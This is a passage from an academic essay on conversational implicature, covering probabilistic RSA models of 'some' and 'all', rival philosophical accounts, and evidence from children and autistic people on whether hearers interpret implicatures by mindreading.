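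Now suppose the colleague knows that the teacher has seen only one pass and has no idea whether everyone passed. The teacher doesn't know which world is the true one, so the natural measure is her *expected* utility, averaged over the worlds she thinks possible. For "all" this is 1/2 × ln 1 + 1/2 × ln 0, which is minus infinity, so she never says it. She says "some" with probability 1 whichever world she is in. The pragmatic listener gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for each world, so the probability that not all passed stays at 1/2, and the listener doesn't take the epistemic step even though no rule forbids it.

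In the next case she knows the results, but there is an even chance that she wants to hide it if everyone passed. If she wants to hide it, she always says "some". Otherwise she behaves as before.

- If all passed, she says "some" with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.
- If not all passed, she says "some" with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.
- The listener multiplies each by 1/2 and gets 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6.
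- The probability that not all passed is (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 3/5.

If he were certain that she wanted to hide the answer, his probability would return to 1/2, as with the ignorant teacher. His beliefs about her would still differ between the two cases, because only the secretive teacher knows the answer.

The speaker in these equations never says anything she thinks might be false, however small the chance, because ln 0 is minus infinity. Barb couldn't say she has to work when she has the day off, and nobody could say "X is a fine friend" about a traitor. To include liars, a modeller has to change the speaker's goal. For irony, her goal might be to convey how she feels about X instead of what X is like.

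### Two experiments

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested what their version of the model predicts about speakers who have seen only part of the evidence. Participants read about three objects that might have a certain property and learned whether a speaker had looked at one, two or all three of them. The speaker then made a statement using "some" or a number word, and participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of objects with the property, from zero to three, according to how likely they thought each was.

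Number words are a finer test than "some". Goodman and Stuhlmüller take "one" to mean "at least one", with "not more than one" as an implicature. If the speaker has looked at all three objects and says "one", the listener should bet that exactly one has the property. If she has looked at only two, the listener can rule out a total of three, because she would have said "two" if both had the property, but the object she hasn't looked at could bring the total to two. If she has looked at only one, the total could be one, two or three. So the speaker's ignorance should sometimes remove the whole implicature and sometimes only part of it.

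The bets followed this pattern. People bet much more on "not all", and on the exact number, when the speaker had seen everything, and Goodman and Stuhlmüller report that the model also fitted the amounts well. However, participants also bet on what the speaker knew, and the main analysis left out trials on which that bet was $70 or lower. The result therefore shows how people interpret "some" once they have a firm view of the speaker's knowledge, but not how often they form one. Porrini and colleagues made the same complaint about experiments that draw attention to the speaker's mind.

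The fit also depends on details that the three equations leave open. In *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, Schwarz examines two versions of the model from an online textbook, using a story about how many of three apples are red. He finds that the first makes very implausible predictions and the second is very complicated. He then builds a simpler version that gives the desired results. This is a respectable way to develop a model, but he had those results in mind before he built it.

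Erica Yoon and colleagues (2020) studied speakers with more than one goal. Participants read stories in which, for example, someone had written a poem and asked a friend what she thought of it. Each story gave the friend's real opinion, on a scale of zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, to make the other person feel good, or both. Participants chose her reply by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Another group had judged which replies were literally true for each number of hearts.

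In Yoon and colleagues' model, the speaker's utility is a weighted sum of three things: how informative her reply is, how good it makes the poet think the poem was, and how far it makes her look both honest and kind. If she thinks the poem is awful, "It was terrible" scores well on the first and "It was amazing" on the second. "It wasn't terrible" scores fairly badly on both, since it is vague and not much of a compliment, but it scores well on the third because it shows that she is trying to be nice without quite lying. Participants did tend to choose negated replies like this when the speaker had a low opinion of the poem and wanted to be both accurate and kind.

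The full model accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in participants' choices and did better than versions with only one or two of the goals. This fit is impressive, but the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices. They also tested how people choose what to say, and told participants the speaker's goals in advance. A poet who hears "It wasn't terrible" from a friend has to work out from those words both what the friend thought and how kind the friend was trying to be.

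### Too many explanations

The poet's problem is another case of the holism of belief and desire, and the teacher's example shows how serious it can be. When there was an even chance that she was being secretive, the colleague gave "not all" a probability of 3/5. Suppose instead he is sure that she is open, but thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know whether everyone passed. If all passed, she says "some" with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. If not all did, she says it with probability 1. These probabilities are the same as before, so he again gives "not all" a probability of 3/5.

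Even finding out the results wouldn't help him decide between the two stories. If he learns that everyone passed after all, the probability that she was hiding it is (1/2 × 1) ÷ (2/3) = 3/4 in the first story, and the probability that she didn't know is also 3/4 in the second. A different sort of evidence would help, such as a pile of unmarked exams on her desk.

Defenders of these models can reply that real hearers often can't tell ignorance from discretion, and that a model that assigns probability to both describes their situation better than Grice's definition, which requires the hearer to make a single supposition. The hearer can also get more evidence, as the station clerk did by asking. This reply seems right about the hearer.

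A theorist who can add whatever goals and prior probabilities she likes can make the equations fit almost any interpretation, so a good fit shows very little. This is less of a problem in the experiments above, because the researchers told participants what the speaker had seen or what she wanted. In ordinary conversation, listeners have to infer this themselves. Alan guesses what Barb wants from what he knows about her and about jobs and parties, and the equations take all of that as given.

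### Does anyone listen literally?

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, object to the first equation. They work within relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's alternative to Grice's maxims, and don't see how a literal listener has a useful role in Grice's reasoning. Grice's speaker expects the hearer to work out what she means, but the speaker in the second equation chooses her words for somebody who will take them literally. Unger and Buschmeier therefore think "naive speaker" is a better name for her than the usual "pragmatic speaker". They accept that such a speaker makes sense in a game with a few words and no grammar, but doubt that she does in real conversation.

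Unger and Buschmeier use an example from Wilson and Sperber. Alan Jones asks Lisa to join him for supper, and she says, "No, thanks. I've eaten." Taken literally, she has eaten at some time in her life, which is no reason to refuse a meal. She means that she has eaten *supper*, *this evening*, and Alan has to fill that in before he can see why she is refusing. Unger and Buschmeier hold that he never considers the bare literal meaning, so a model of how he interprets her shouldn't include a listener who stops at that meaning.

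One reply is that the literal listener needn't be a stage in anyone's thinking. The colleague's inference assumes that a teacher who believed all had passed would have said so. That assumption depends on "all" being more informative than "some", and the first equation measures how much more. Grice's own pattern also starts from what the speaker has said, so it too relies on conventional meaning. This defence works well for "some" and "all", whose meanings aren't in doubt, but it doesn't help with "I've eaten", where it isn't obvious what should go into T(*u*, *w*).

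The model also has trouble with "Some or all of the students passed." This sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as "Some of the students passed", so the literal listener treats the two alike. The speaker's scores for them can differ only in cost, because one is longer. That cost is the same in every world, so it multiplies both of the pragmatic listener's numbers by the same factor and cancels when he divides by the total. He therefore has to draw the same conclusion from both sentences, but people don't, since "some or all" suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether all the students passed.

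Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, address such difficulties by letting the listener be unsure what the words mean. "Some" might mean "at least some" or "some but not all", and the listener works out the meaning and the state of the world together, by asking which combination would best explain the speaker's choice of words. An ignorant speaker can then have a reason to use the longer sentence, because it prevents the listener from taking "some" in the narrower sense. Unger and Buschmeier grant that this is close in spirit to relevance theory, since the hearer adjusts what the words mean and what they imply at the same time. The objection is much weaker against this model because the literal listener no longer decides what "some" means, but it still partly applies because each candidate meaning has its own literal listener.

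Unger and Buschmeier's own model does without him, but the theorist has to supply a short list of interpretations, ordered by how easily they come to mind. Unger and Buschmeier acknowledge that the experimenter sets this order arbitrarily. The model's interpretation of Lisa's reply depends on "eaten supper this evening" being near the top of the list.

### Processes or results

When the colleague hears "some", he might do something in his head that approximates the calculation, though nobody supposes that he actually divides 1/2 by 2/3. He might also reach the same conclusions in another way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's bets can't show which, because someone with a simple rule, that "some" means "not all" if the speaker has seen everything, would place fairly similar bets without imagining any alternatives. An average bet of $75 on "not all" could also arise in more than one way. Everybody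 might be 75 per cent sure, as in the model, or three people in four might be certain and the fourth might not have drawn the inference at all.

Evidence about timing should be more informative. But even if Bergen and Grodner are right that readers consider a speaker's knowledge mid-sentence, this shows only that the speaker's knowledge matters early, not that readers consider what else the speaker could have said.

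There are also reasons to doubt that people could do the full calculation. The hearer would have to consider every utterance the speaker might have chosen and every world she might have been describing, and outside the laboratory both are unlimited. Plan recognition has the same difficulty. Researchers who began building a spoken dialogue system in 1994 ruled out general plan recognition from the start because it wouldn't run in real time.

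Unger and Buschmeier draw on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who thinks that models of this kind set a standard for how well someone could do but reveal little about how people do it. He expects people to use quick rules that suit a particular kind of problem. In Unger and Buschmeier's example, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she says that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. They spell out Peter's reasoning on Gricean lines in eight steps, several of them about what Mary can expect him to see. On relevance theory, he needs only three: he expects her to accept or refuse, he expects her to be polite about it, and he takes the first interpretation that comes to mind and satisfies him. This is quicker, and Peter may hardly have to think about Mary's mind. But she still has to think about his, because she must choose words for which the first interpretation that satisfies him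 is the one she wants.

Cohen and Perrault called their work a theory of *competence*, which describes the plans that could lie behind an utterance, and said that a theory of the process would need its own evidence. They doubted that there is only one process, since different people may do it differently. They hoped to model something that a person *could* do and converse successfully. Grice's pattern for working out an implicature requires no more than this.

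## Accounts of implicature that do without the speaker's mind

Even if hearers could work out implicatures by reasoning about the speaker's beliefs and desires, they may not need to. In "Situated Inference versus Conversational Implicature" (2001), the philosopher Christopher Gauker argues that in Grice's standard cases the hearer can infer the extra content from what the speaker literally said and the situation in which she said it, without considering what she has in mind.

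### Inferring from the situation

Applied to the driver who has run out of petrol, the argument goes like this:

1. The passer-by said that there is a garage round the corner, and the driver has no reason to doubt it.
2. The driver knows that garages usually sell petrol and are usually open at this time of day.
3. From 1 and 2 he can infer that he can probably get petrol round the corner.
4. To infer this, he doesn't have to think about what the passer-by believes about the garage's opening hours, or what the passer-by wants him to conclude.
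5. So he can get the extra content without ascribing those attitudes.

This is plausible, since the driver would have drawn the same conclusion if he had seen the garage himself. Similarly, Alan could have learned from the rota that Barb wouldn't be at the party.

A Gricean might reply that Alan can also infer that Barb will earn some money this evening, though she didn't mean that. If she turns up at the party after all, Alan can complain that she misled him, but he can't complain if her employer fails to pay her. Gauker's argument explains how Alan gets both pieces of information, but not why only one of them is part of what she told him.

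The situation may also not determine what the hearer should infer. In one of Kasmirli's examples, Freda asks why they should vote for Smith, and Jack replies, "She has a strong policy on protecting frogs." If Jack is devoted to amphibians, he has given a reason to vote for her, but if he thinks frogs are a trivial issue, he has implied that there is no good reason. Freda can't tell which from the facts about Smith and frogs. Gauker could count Jack's attitude to frogs as part of the situation, but then Freda would have to consider what Jack has in mind.

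The argument is weakest where the hearer learns something from what the speaker *didn't* say. The colleague infers that some students failed because the teacher said "some" when she could have said "all". The fact that some passed is no evidence that others failed. Gauker could reply that when people say "some", it usually turns out not to be all, much as spots usually turn out to be measles. But this regularity fails when the speaker has seen only half the results, and people rely on it less when they know this, as Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants did. A hearer who makes this adjustment is thinking about what the speaker knows.

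### What a hearer is entitled to infer

Other philosophers allow the hearer to think about the speaker's mind but deny that her actual intentions determine what she implicated. Bianchi, in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, attributes a *normative* view of this kind to Marina Sbisà, Mitchell Green, Gauker and Saul. In Sbisà's version, an implicature is an inference licensed by a text that enriches or corrects that text. The speaker may not believe it, but she *should* accept it, so she can be wrong about what she has implicated. Sbisà makes an exception where it would be absurd or contradictory to attribute the implicature to the speaker.

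The case for this view is roughly as follows:

1. We hold speakers responsible for what their words suggest, and "I didn't mean that" isn't always an excuse.
2. What a speaker is responsible for suggesting depends on what her hearers were entitled to conclude.
3. So what she implicates depends on what they were entitled to conclude, whatever she intended.

Kasmirli supports the first premise with an example. Donald phones Rita to ask about her former student Omar, who has applied for a job in Donald's department. Rita thinks Omar is an excellent philosopher. He is also exceptionally kind and spends all his spare time on charitable work, and she is so eager to tell Donald this that she forgets to say how good he is at philosophy. Donald concludes that Omar is a poor philosopher and turns him down. When Rita realises what happened, she may well feel guilty for misrepresenting Omar.

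Bianchi rejects the view because she holds that speakers must mean what they implicate, and she thinks even Saul is reluctant to give this up. Saul imagines a professor who praises a student's typing because she thinks he wants a job as a typist, when he has applied for a philosophy job. The hiring committee seem fully entitled to infer that he is a poor philosopher. If entitlement were enough, this would be an ordinary conversational implicature, but Saul doesn't count it as one.

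However, Bianchi thinks that to implicate something, a speaker must not only mean it but also make her intention available, so that her audience could normally work it out. In another of Saul's cases, a professor's letter about Wesley praises only his punctuality, his taste in fonts and his "encyclopaedic" knowledge of illegal drugs. The committee skim the letter, notice the word "encyclopaedic", and hire him. Bianchi says that the professor has still implicated that Wesley is no good, although she hasn't communicated it. Similarly, if you tell someone that George is Hellenic, you have said that he is Greek even if your hearer doesn't know the word.

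Kasmirli offers a way to settle the disagreement about Rita by distinguishing what an *utterance* implicates from what a *speaker* implicates. Only the second requires the speaker to mean what is implicated. On this view, Rita's utterance implicated that Omar was a poor philosopher, but Rita herself did not implicate it. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement between Sbisà and Bianchi.

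Kasmirli argues that we can't say what a hearer is entitled to infer without mentioning the particular speaker's intentions. Her reason is that any such inference needs background assumptions, and something has to determine which ones the hearer should use. She considers several possibilities for what that might be.

The background assumptions that determine an implicature can't simply be whichever ones are true. Al asks whether Cally will realise that she has been tricked, and Bea says, "She's not Einstein." Suppose that, unknown to anyone, Einstein was rather dim and somebody else did his physics. It would be absurd to conclude that Bea had really implied that Cally is clever, or had implied nothing.

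The background assumptions that an implicature depends on could be the beliefs of the speaker's community, but those beliefs don't always settle what the speaker means. Don asks Ellie whether Senator Bloggs took a bribe, and she says, "Well, he's a Republican." Americans disagree about what that suggests. If Don knows that Ellie distrusts Republicans, he should take her to mean that Bloggs took the bribe.

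That suggests the hearer should use the speaker's *own* beliefs, but Kasmirli concludes that he should use the assumptions the speaker intends him to use. Suppose Don is the father of Ellie's boyfriend and a committed Republican. Ellie is meeting him for the first time and hides her views so as not to offend him. She now intends him to conclude that Bloggs *didn't* take the bribe, and this seems the correct interpretation.

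On Kasmirli's own account, a speaker implicates q by saying p if she means to convey q and her utterance makes q available to a typical audience. The audience may rely on her tone of voice, her gestures, or what they know about her habits, and they don't need to be able to derive q from Grice's maxims. A typical audience consists of competent people to whom the speaker might address the remark, which in some cases may be a single close friend. The test is then close to whether that friend would have understood.

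Sbisà could accept most of this and say that a hearer is entitled to infer whatever the speaker *appears* to intend. Speakers could then still be wrong about what they have implicated. The account also fits Ellie, whose real opinion of Republicans doesn't show. But the hearer would still have to form a view about the speaker's intentions, even though that view doesn't have to be true.

### Commitments first, beliefs later

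The linguist Bart Geurts, who named the competence assumption in the derivation of "not all", has since argued that communication isn't primarily about intentions. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out the dispute. Followers of Grice hold that to perform a speech act is to act with a communicative intention, while Geurts holds that it is to undertake a commitment, a social relation rather than a psychological state. When Barb tells Alan that she has to work, she becomes committed *to Alan* to act consistently with what she said. He can then give her place in his car to someone else, and he has a grievance if she was free all along.

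The argument can be put like this:

1. People talk mainly in order to coordinate what they do.
2. To coordinate with Barb, Alan needs to know what he can hold her to.
3. An utterance commits the speaker publicly, whatever she privately believes or intends.
4. So Alan can coordinate with Barb by keeping track of her commitments, and he only needs to think about her beliefs when something goes wrong.

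Geurts also thinks that belief ascription came later in history. In a talk, Geurts (2019) pointed out that most theorists think communication builds on folk psychology, and said this raises awkward questions about how communication developed and evolved. One that Rakoczy and Behne (2019) raise in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?* is how young children could ever start talking if talking requires such elaborate thoughts about other minds.

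Geurts, in *First Saying, then Believing*, draws on the history of languages, in which verbs of saying often acquire a second use for reporting mental states. In quite a few languages, the literal translation of "Boris said, 'I will win the elections'" can convey that Boris thinks he will win, or that he intends to. This shows where some of the vocabulary for beliefs came from, but it is weaker evidence about when people began to think about beliefs. English speakers say that they "see" a point, but we don't conclude from this that they once had no notion of understanding. A Gricean could add that the first hearers to interpret "said" as "thinks" must already have been able to attribute thoughts to Boris.

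Commitments do help with a gap in Grice's derivation of "not all". It ends with a claim about the teacher's beliefs, but linguists often describe the implicature simply as "not all of them passed". *Intentions, Commitments, and the Derivation of Implicatures* (2024) argues that the two descriptions aren't interchangeable. Suppose a school's press officer reads out a statement that some of the students passed, and has no opinion about the results. The audience can't conclude that she believes some failed, but if it turns out that everyone passed, they can still complain to the school. A Gricean would have to ascribe the belief to whoever wrote the statement, which is reasonable if one person wrote it and less so if a committee did.

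Geurts's main difficulty is explaining which commitments an utterance creates. Barb's words commit her to the claim that she has to work. They also seem to commit her to the claim that she won't go to the party, but not to the claim that she will earn money this evening, though Alan can infer both. The obvious explanation is that she is committed to what she openly meant, but then Alan has to work out what she meant before he knows what he can hold her to.

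*Commitment and communication* (2020) presents theoretical arguments and three studies, none formally preregistered, against the view that people are more committed to what they communicate explicitly than to what they communicate implicitly. If this is right, Geurts can treat implicatures as commitments just as serious as statements. But hearers can't read these commitments off the words, so it becomes more important to explain how they identify them. Morency, Oswald and Saussure look at commitment from the hearer's side, and argue that attributing a commitment to a speaker ultimately concerns mental representations, including her intentions and beliefs. If so, keeping track of commitments is itself partly mindreading.

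A defender of Geurts could reply that Alan needs to know only Barb's *public* goals. When she answered him, she openly took on the goal of answering his question, so her answer commits her to whatever it implies about the party. This explains Barb's case and that of the passer-by who stops to help. It doesn't explain the case of Jack and the frogs, because Jack takes on the same goal whether he is recommending Smith or mocking her.

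### Rules of language

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, in *Imagination and Convention* (2015), argue that linguistic rules determine much of what people call implicature. "Can you pass the salt?" is a good example. On Grice's view, the hearer sees that the speaker can hardly be curious about his abilities, and infers that she wants the salt. The argument against this is:

1. If he worked out the request from what a reasonable speaker would want, then another question with the same literal meaning should work equally well.
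2. "Are you able to pass the salt?" has almost the same literal meaning, but it is a much less natural way to ask. It is also odd to add "please" in the middle of it, whereas "Can you please pass the salt?" is fine.
3. So the request comes at least partly from a rule about the words "can you", which English speakers have to learn.

Lepore and Stone also appeal to rules about how one sentence may relate to the next, for example as its result or its explanation. Carston, in *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, gives the example "She insulted him and he left the room", which suggests that he left because of the insult. A Gricean can say that "and" means only that both things happened, and that hearers assume the speaker is describing events in order. But in "Max fell. John pushed him", the push normally explains the fall, although it is mentioned second. Joining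 the sentences with "and" removes that interpretation. A general expectation that speakers will be orderly doesn't predict this, but a rule about "and" would.

Lepore and Stone still think a speaker's intentions matter, but mainly for choosing between interpretations that the rules of the language allow, as when a hearer decides which sense of "bank" the speaker has in mind. In cases the rules don't cover, such as metaphor, they think the speaker invites the hearer to explore an idea imaginatively, often with no definite further proposition for the hearer to recover.

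The linguist Jerry Morgan had given Griceans a reply in 1978, when he suggested that "Can you pass the salt?" keeps its literal meaning but is used so often to make requests that hearers no longer need to go through the reasoning. On this view, the convention is about how people use the sentence, not what it means. This would explain why "Yes, here you are" answers both the question and the request.

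Barb's answer is harder for Lepore and Stone to explain. Alan might follow a rule to treat "I have to work" as bearing on his question about the party. But the same rule would apply if she had said "I've just bought a new dress", which suggests that she *is* going. Alan interprets the two answers differently because of what he knows about jobs, dresses and parties, so he needs either Gauker's kind of inference or Grice's. The case for rules is strong for "can you" and "and", but it is hard to see how to extend it to the one-off remarks that Grice started with.

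### A specialised process for recognising intentions

Relevance theorists agree with Grice that the hearer has to recognise what the speaker intends, but they disagree with him about how the hearer does it. Carston describes the contrast by distinguishing two levels of explanation. At the *personal* level, we explain what people do by what they believe and want. At the *sub-personal* level, we describe the mechanisms in their heads that produce the behaviour, and these mechanisms needn't resemble reasons. Grice's pattern for working out an implicature belongs to the personal level.

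In "Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading" (2002), Sperber and Wilson proposed that a specialised mechanism, or *module*, interprets communication. The module is fast and automatic, responds only to communicative behaviour, and has its own procedures. In Carston's example, it starts with "she has said it is late" and ends with "she intends me to believe that it is time to leave." The hearer reaches this thought about the speaker's mind without considering her reasons. The module may be part of a larger one for mindreading in general.

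Sperber and Wilson argue for a separate mechanism because ordinary methods of identifying intentions don't suit speech. When we watch somebody act, we can often see what her action brings about and ask which of its effects she would have wanted. But a speaker gets her effect largely *by* getting the hearer to recognise her intention, so the hearer can't observe the effect first and infer the intention from it. A speaker could also mean far more things by a sentence than someone reaching for a cup, say, could plausibly be trying to achieve.

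The hearer accepts the first interpretation that is as relevant as he expected, as Peter did when Mary replied to his offer of coffee. Carston describes coming into the kitchen at breakfast, seeing her companion searching the bottom of a cupboard, and saying "On the top shelf." He is already thinking about the marmalade he is looking for, so he doesn't need to ask himself why she used a sentence fragment.

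This is less of a challenge to Grice than it may seem, because he didn't claim that hearers consciously go through his steps, and an automatic process could reach the same conclusions. The difference matters more when the hearer's first interpretation is wrong. In 1994, Sperber described three kinds of hearer. A naively optimistic hearer accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough. A cautious one allows for the speaker's incompetence, and asks what she might have *thought* would be relevant enough to him. The most sophisticated hearer also allows for dishonesty, and asks what she might have thought he would *think* relevant enough. So even in relevance theory, coping with confused or devious speakers requires attributing beliefs to them.

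### Three awkward speakers

Rita's case tests these theories because she doesn't notice what her words suggest. Another test is the passer-by who directs the driver to a garage that closed at noon, when the driver has seen the sign and realises that the passer-by hasn't. In a third case, from Kasmirli, a professor writes a glowing reference for Dido, who is a poor philosopher, and ends it by stressing that she, the professor, is a biscuit. She thinks the committee will take this as a sign to ignore everything above it, but they are merely baffled.

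Rita and the biscuit letter are Kasmirli's inventions, so some of these verdicts apply a theory to a case that its author didn't discuss.

| Theory | Rita: Omar is a poor philosopher | Passer-by: the garage may be open | Biscuit letter: ignore the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grice's definition | Not implicated, because she doesn't realise Donald could work it out | Implicated, but false | Arguably implicated |
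| Gauker | Donald can infer it, if references that omit ability usually go with weak candidates | The driver can't infer it, since he knows the garage is shut | Nobody can infer it |
| Sbisà | Implicated | Implicated | Not implicated |
| Bianchi | Not implicated, because she doesn't mean it | Implicated | Not implicated, because it isn't available |
| Kasmirli | Her utterance implicates it, but she doesn't | Implicated | Not implicated |
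| Geurts | She is committed to it until she corrects it | He is committed to it | She isn't committed to it |
| Lepore and Stone | No rule supplies it | Conveyed only if a rule links his reply to the driver's problem | No rule supplies it |
| Relevance theory | Not implicated, though Donald may think it is | Implicated | She tries to convey it and fails |

The theories disagree most about Rita, but much of that disagreement is about whether "implicate" should cover what people suggest by accident. Donald's mistake is understandable on any of these theories. He would have avoided it by asking whether Rita had just got carried away, which is a question about her state of mind.

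The passer-by example is a better test of whether hearers can interpret an utterance without considering the speaker's mind. If the driver only combines what the passer-by said with what he knows about the situation, he learns nothing new, because he already knew that there was a shut garage round the corner. But he can also tell that the passer-by wanted to help and hadn't seen the sign, so it is worth asking him about other garages. The driver can even correct him by saying "No, it's closed", although the passer-by never said that it was open. Geurts can explain this correction as rejecting something the passer-by had committed himself to. But to decide whether to trust the passer-by's next suggestion, the driver has to know whether the passer-by was mistaken or lying, and his commitment would be the same in either case.

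The biscuit letter is the one case where Grice's definition looks worse than nearly all its rivals. Kasmirli thinks it plausible that only the professor's interpretation would make sense of the last sentence, and the professor believes that the committee can work this out. Grice's third condition is therefore satisfied, since it requires only that the speaker *thinks* her audience can do so. Kasmirli's amendment is that a typical audience must actually be able to work it out. Accepting this is simpler than objecting, as a Gricean might, that the committee could suppose the professor was ill or joking, in which case her interpretation isn't required. The amendment still allows some strange hints. If Diane and Carl both belonged to a cult that believed in alien doctors, he would understand from her remark about the flying saucer that he could get help.

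## Evidence from children, autism, brain imaging and language models

If hearers understand implicatures by mindreading (attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the speaker), then people who are bad at mindreading should have trouble with implicatures. Researchers have tested this on young children and autistic people, and have looked at which parts of the brain people use to interpret indirect remarks. Language models are a useful comparison because they can often interpret such remarks, but it is unclear whether they do any mindreading.

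### Children who talk before they understand false beliefs

The standard test of mindreading in children comes from Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), and its best-known version uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Sally's belief must be false, because otherwise a child who knew nothing about beliefs could answer correctly by saying where the marble is. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 such studies. Children aged two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time, and accuracy reached 50 per cent at about three years and eight months.

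By that age most children have been talking for a couple of years. Richard Breheny, who later ran the eye-tracking study with the spoons and forks, built an argument on this in "Communication and Folk Psychology" (2006):

1. According to Grice, and to Sperber and Wilson, communicating involves thoughts about what other people believe and intend.
2. Children under four communicate competently.
3. Children under four haven't mastered belief-desire psychology.
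4. So these accounts are wrong about what basic communication involves.

Breheny offered a more minimal account of communication, and argued that if such an account works, it undermines the others.

Even children under four can understand some implicatures. Cornelia Schulze, Susanne Grassmann and Michael Tomasello (2013) tested 52 people (three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults) on replies such as "we have no milk" to an offer of cereal. The three-year-olds understood that the speaker was turning the cereal down. The reply is very similar to Barb's answer to Alan.

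Premise 3 is the weak point. A child who fails the test with Sally may still know that people want different things and that someone may not know what is in a box. The three-year-olds in the cereal experiment needed to think only about what the speaker wanted, since everything she believed was true. So the experiment shows that children can understand some implicatures before they can pass a false-belief test, but not that they do it without mindreading.

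Some psychologists deny premise 3, because infants seem to pass false-belief tests that don't require them to answer a question. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) had 56 infants aged 15 months watch an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved while she couldn't see it. In those versions, the infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they expected her to act on her false belief.

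Victoria Southgate, Coralie Chevallier and Gergely Csibra (2010) gave 17-month-olds a task closer to conversation. An adult put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes and left, and somebody else swapped them. When the adult came back, she pointed to one box, said there was a "sefo" in it, and asked the infant for the sefo. Infants tended to go to the other box, which now held the object she had originally put in the box she pointed to. If this finding is right, infants use a speaker's false belief to work out what she is referring to, and premise 3 is false.

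But when Lisa Wenzel and colleagues (2020) repeated the sefo experiment in two laboratories, with 17-month-olds and older children, they could not reproduce the result. Only adults showed any sign of understanding false beliefs on this task. Children who passed the ordinary test, in which they answer a question, still failed this one, so it may be a poor measure of what children understand. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate, with adults, four well-known tests that measure where people look before an actor moves. Only one result replicated, and it disappeared once they removed a flaw in the test's design. These failures leave the case against premise 3 much weaker than it looked in 2010, though they don't show that infants lack a grasp of belief.

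Conversely, children who easily pass the false-belief test with Sally often miss scalar implicatures. Ira Noveck (2001) asked French speakers whether they agreed with statements like "Some giraffes have long necks". Eight-year-olds accepted them about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for adults. If mindreading were all that children needed to understand these implicatures, the eight-year-olds should have done much better.

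Lara Hochstein and colleagues (2016) tested whether children miss scalar implicatures because they can't reason about what a speaker knows. They compared scalar implicatures with *ignorance implicatures*, as when someone says "the cup or the plate", which conveys that she doesn't know which. Five-year-olds understood the ignorance implicatures but not the scalar ones. This suggests that they can reason about a speaker's knowledge, but don't think of "all" when they hear "some". David Barner, Neon Brooks and Alan Bale (2011) had found that four-year-olds often accept even "*only* some of the animals are sleeping" when all of them are asleep, an error that a better understanding of the speaker's mind wouldn't correct.

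### Autism and two kinds of implicature

Many autistic people find irony and hints difficult. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that 16 of 20 autistic children failed the test with Sally. Francesca Happé (1993) connected these two facts in "Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism". She divided 18 autistic people into three groups of six. One group failed ordinary false-belief tests. Another passed those but failed *second-order* tests, which ask what one person thinks that another person thinks. The third group passed both.

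Happé got her predictions from relevance theory. A hearer can understand a simile, such as "her face was like a beetroot", by taking the words literally. To understand a metaphor, the hearer has to see what thought the speaker is trying to convey. An ironic speaker expresses an attitude to a thought that she attributes to someone else, or to people in general, so the hearer has to think about a thought about a thought. In one of Happé's stories, David is helping to make a cake and puts the eggs in with their shells on. One adult might say that his head is made out of wood (a metaphor), and another, "What a clever boy you are, David!" (irony).

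The results matched the predictions. All three groups understood similes. The group that failed the ordinary false-belief tests had trouble with metaphors, and only the group that passed the second-order tests did well on irony. But each group had only six people, so a few unusual individuals could have changed the results a lot. People who pass false-belief tests also tend to have larger vocabularies and better grammar, so the results might reflect language skill.

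Courtenay Norbury (2005) tested this second possibility with 94 children who had communication impairments, some of them autistic, and 34 other children. Those with poor language skills did badly on metaphors whether or not they had autistic features. Vocabulary and knowledge of word meanings predicted performance better than false-belief tests did, and children could pass a false-belief test and still not understand metaphors. So Happé's account of metaphor is probably wrong, though these results don't apply to irony.

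Clara Andrés-Roqueta and Napoleon Katsos (2017) distinguished two kinds of pragmatics, which would explain these mixed findings. In *linguistic pragmatics*, a hearer needs only a good command of the language and of conversational norms, such as being informative. In *social pragmatics*, she must also work out what the speaker thinks or feels. In their view, scalar implicatures usually belong to the first kind and irony to the second. They therefore expect autistic people with good language skills to do well with "some" and worse with irony.

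The first half of this prediction has decent support. Judith Pijnacker and colleagues (2009) and Coralie Chevallier and colleagues (2010) found that autistic adults and adolescents with good language skills draw scalar implicatures about as often as other people. In 2020 Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos compared autistic children with non-autistic children who had a language disorder. Both groups' results on linguistic pragmatics were in line with their language skills, but the autistic children had additional trouble with social pragmatics.

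However, "some" doesn't belong wholly to one kind. Readers of "Some elephants have trunks" don't have to wonder what the speaker has seen, because everybody knows that elephants have trunks. But when a teacher with half the exams still to mark tells a colleague "Some of the students passed", the colleague has to think about what the teacher knows. Experiments with sentences like the one about elephants can show that autistic people notice that "all" would have been more informative, but not that they can take the epistemic step or avoid taking it when they should. It would make more sense to classify particular occasions than types of implicature.

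Mikhail Kissine and colleagues (2015) tested how fifteen autistic children aged 7 to 12 responded to the same sentence in two situations. While the children were dressing a Mr Potato Head toy, an adult used the sentence as an indirect request to put a garment on the toy, and they did so. When somebody else used it to comment on a picture, the children didn't treat it as a request, so they hadn't just learned to associate the words with an action. But they could have used the situation, as Gauker suggests, without thinking about either speaker's beliefs. The study is therefore better evidence against a general pragmatic deficit in autism than for any particular account of how hearers interpret requests.

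### Which brain networks people use

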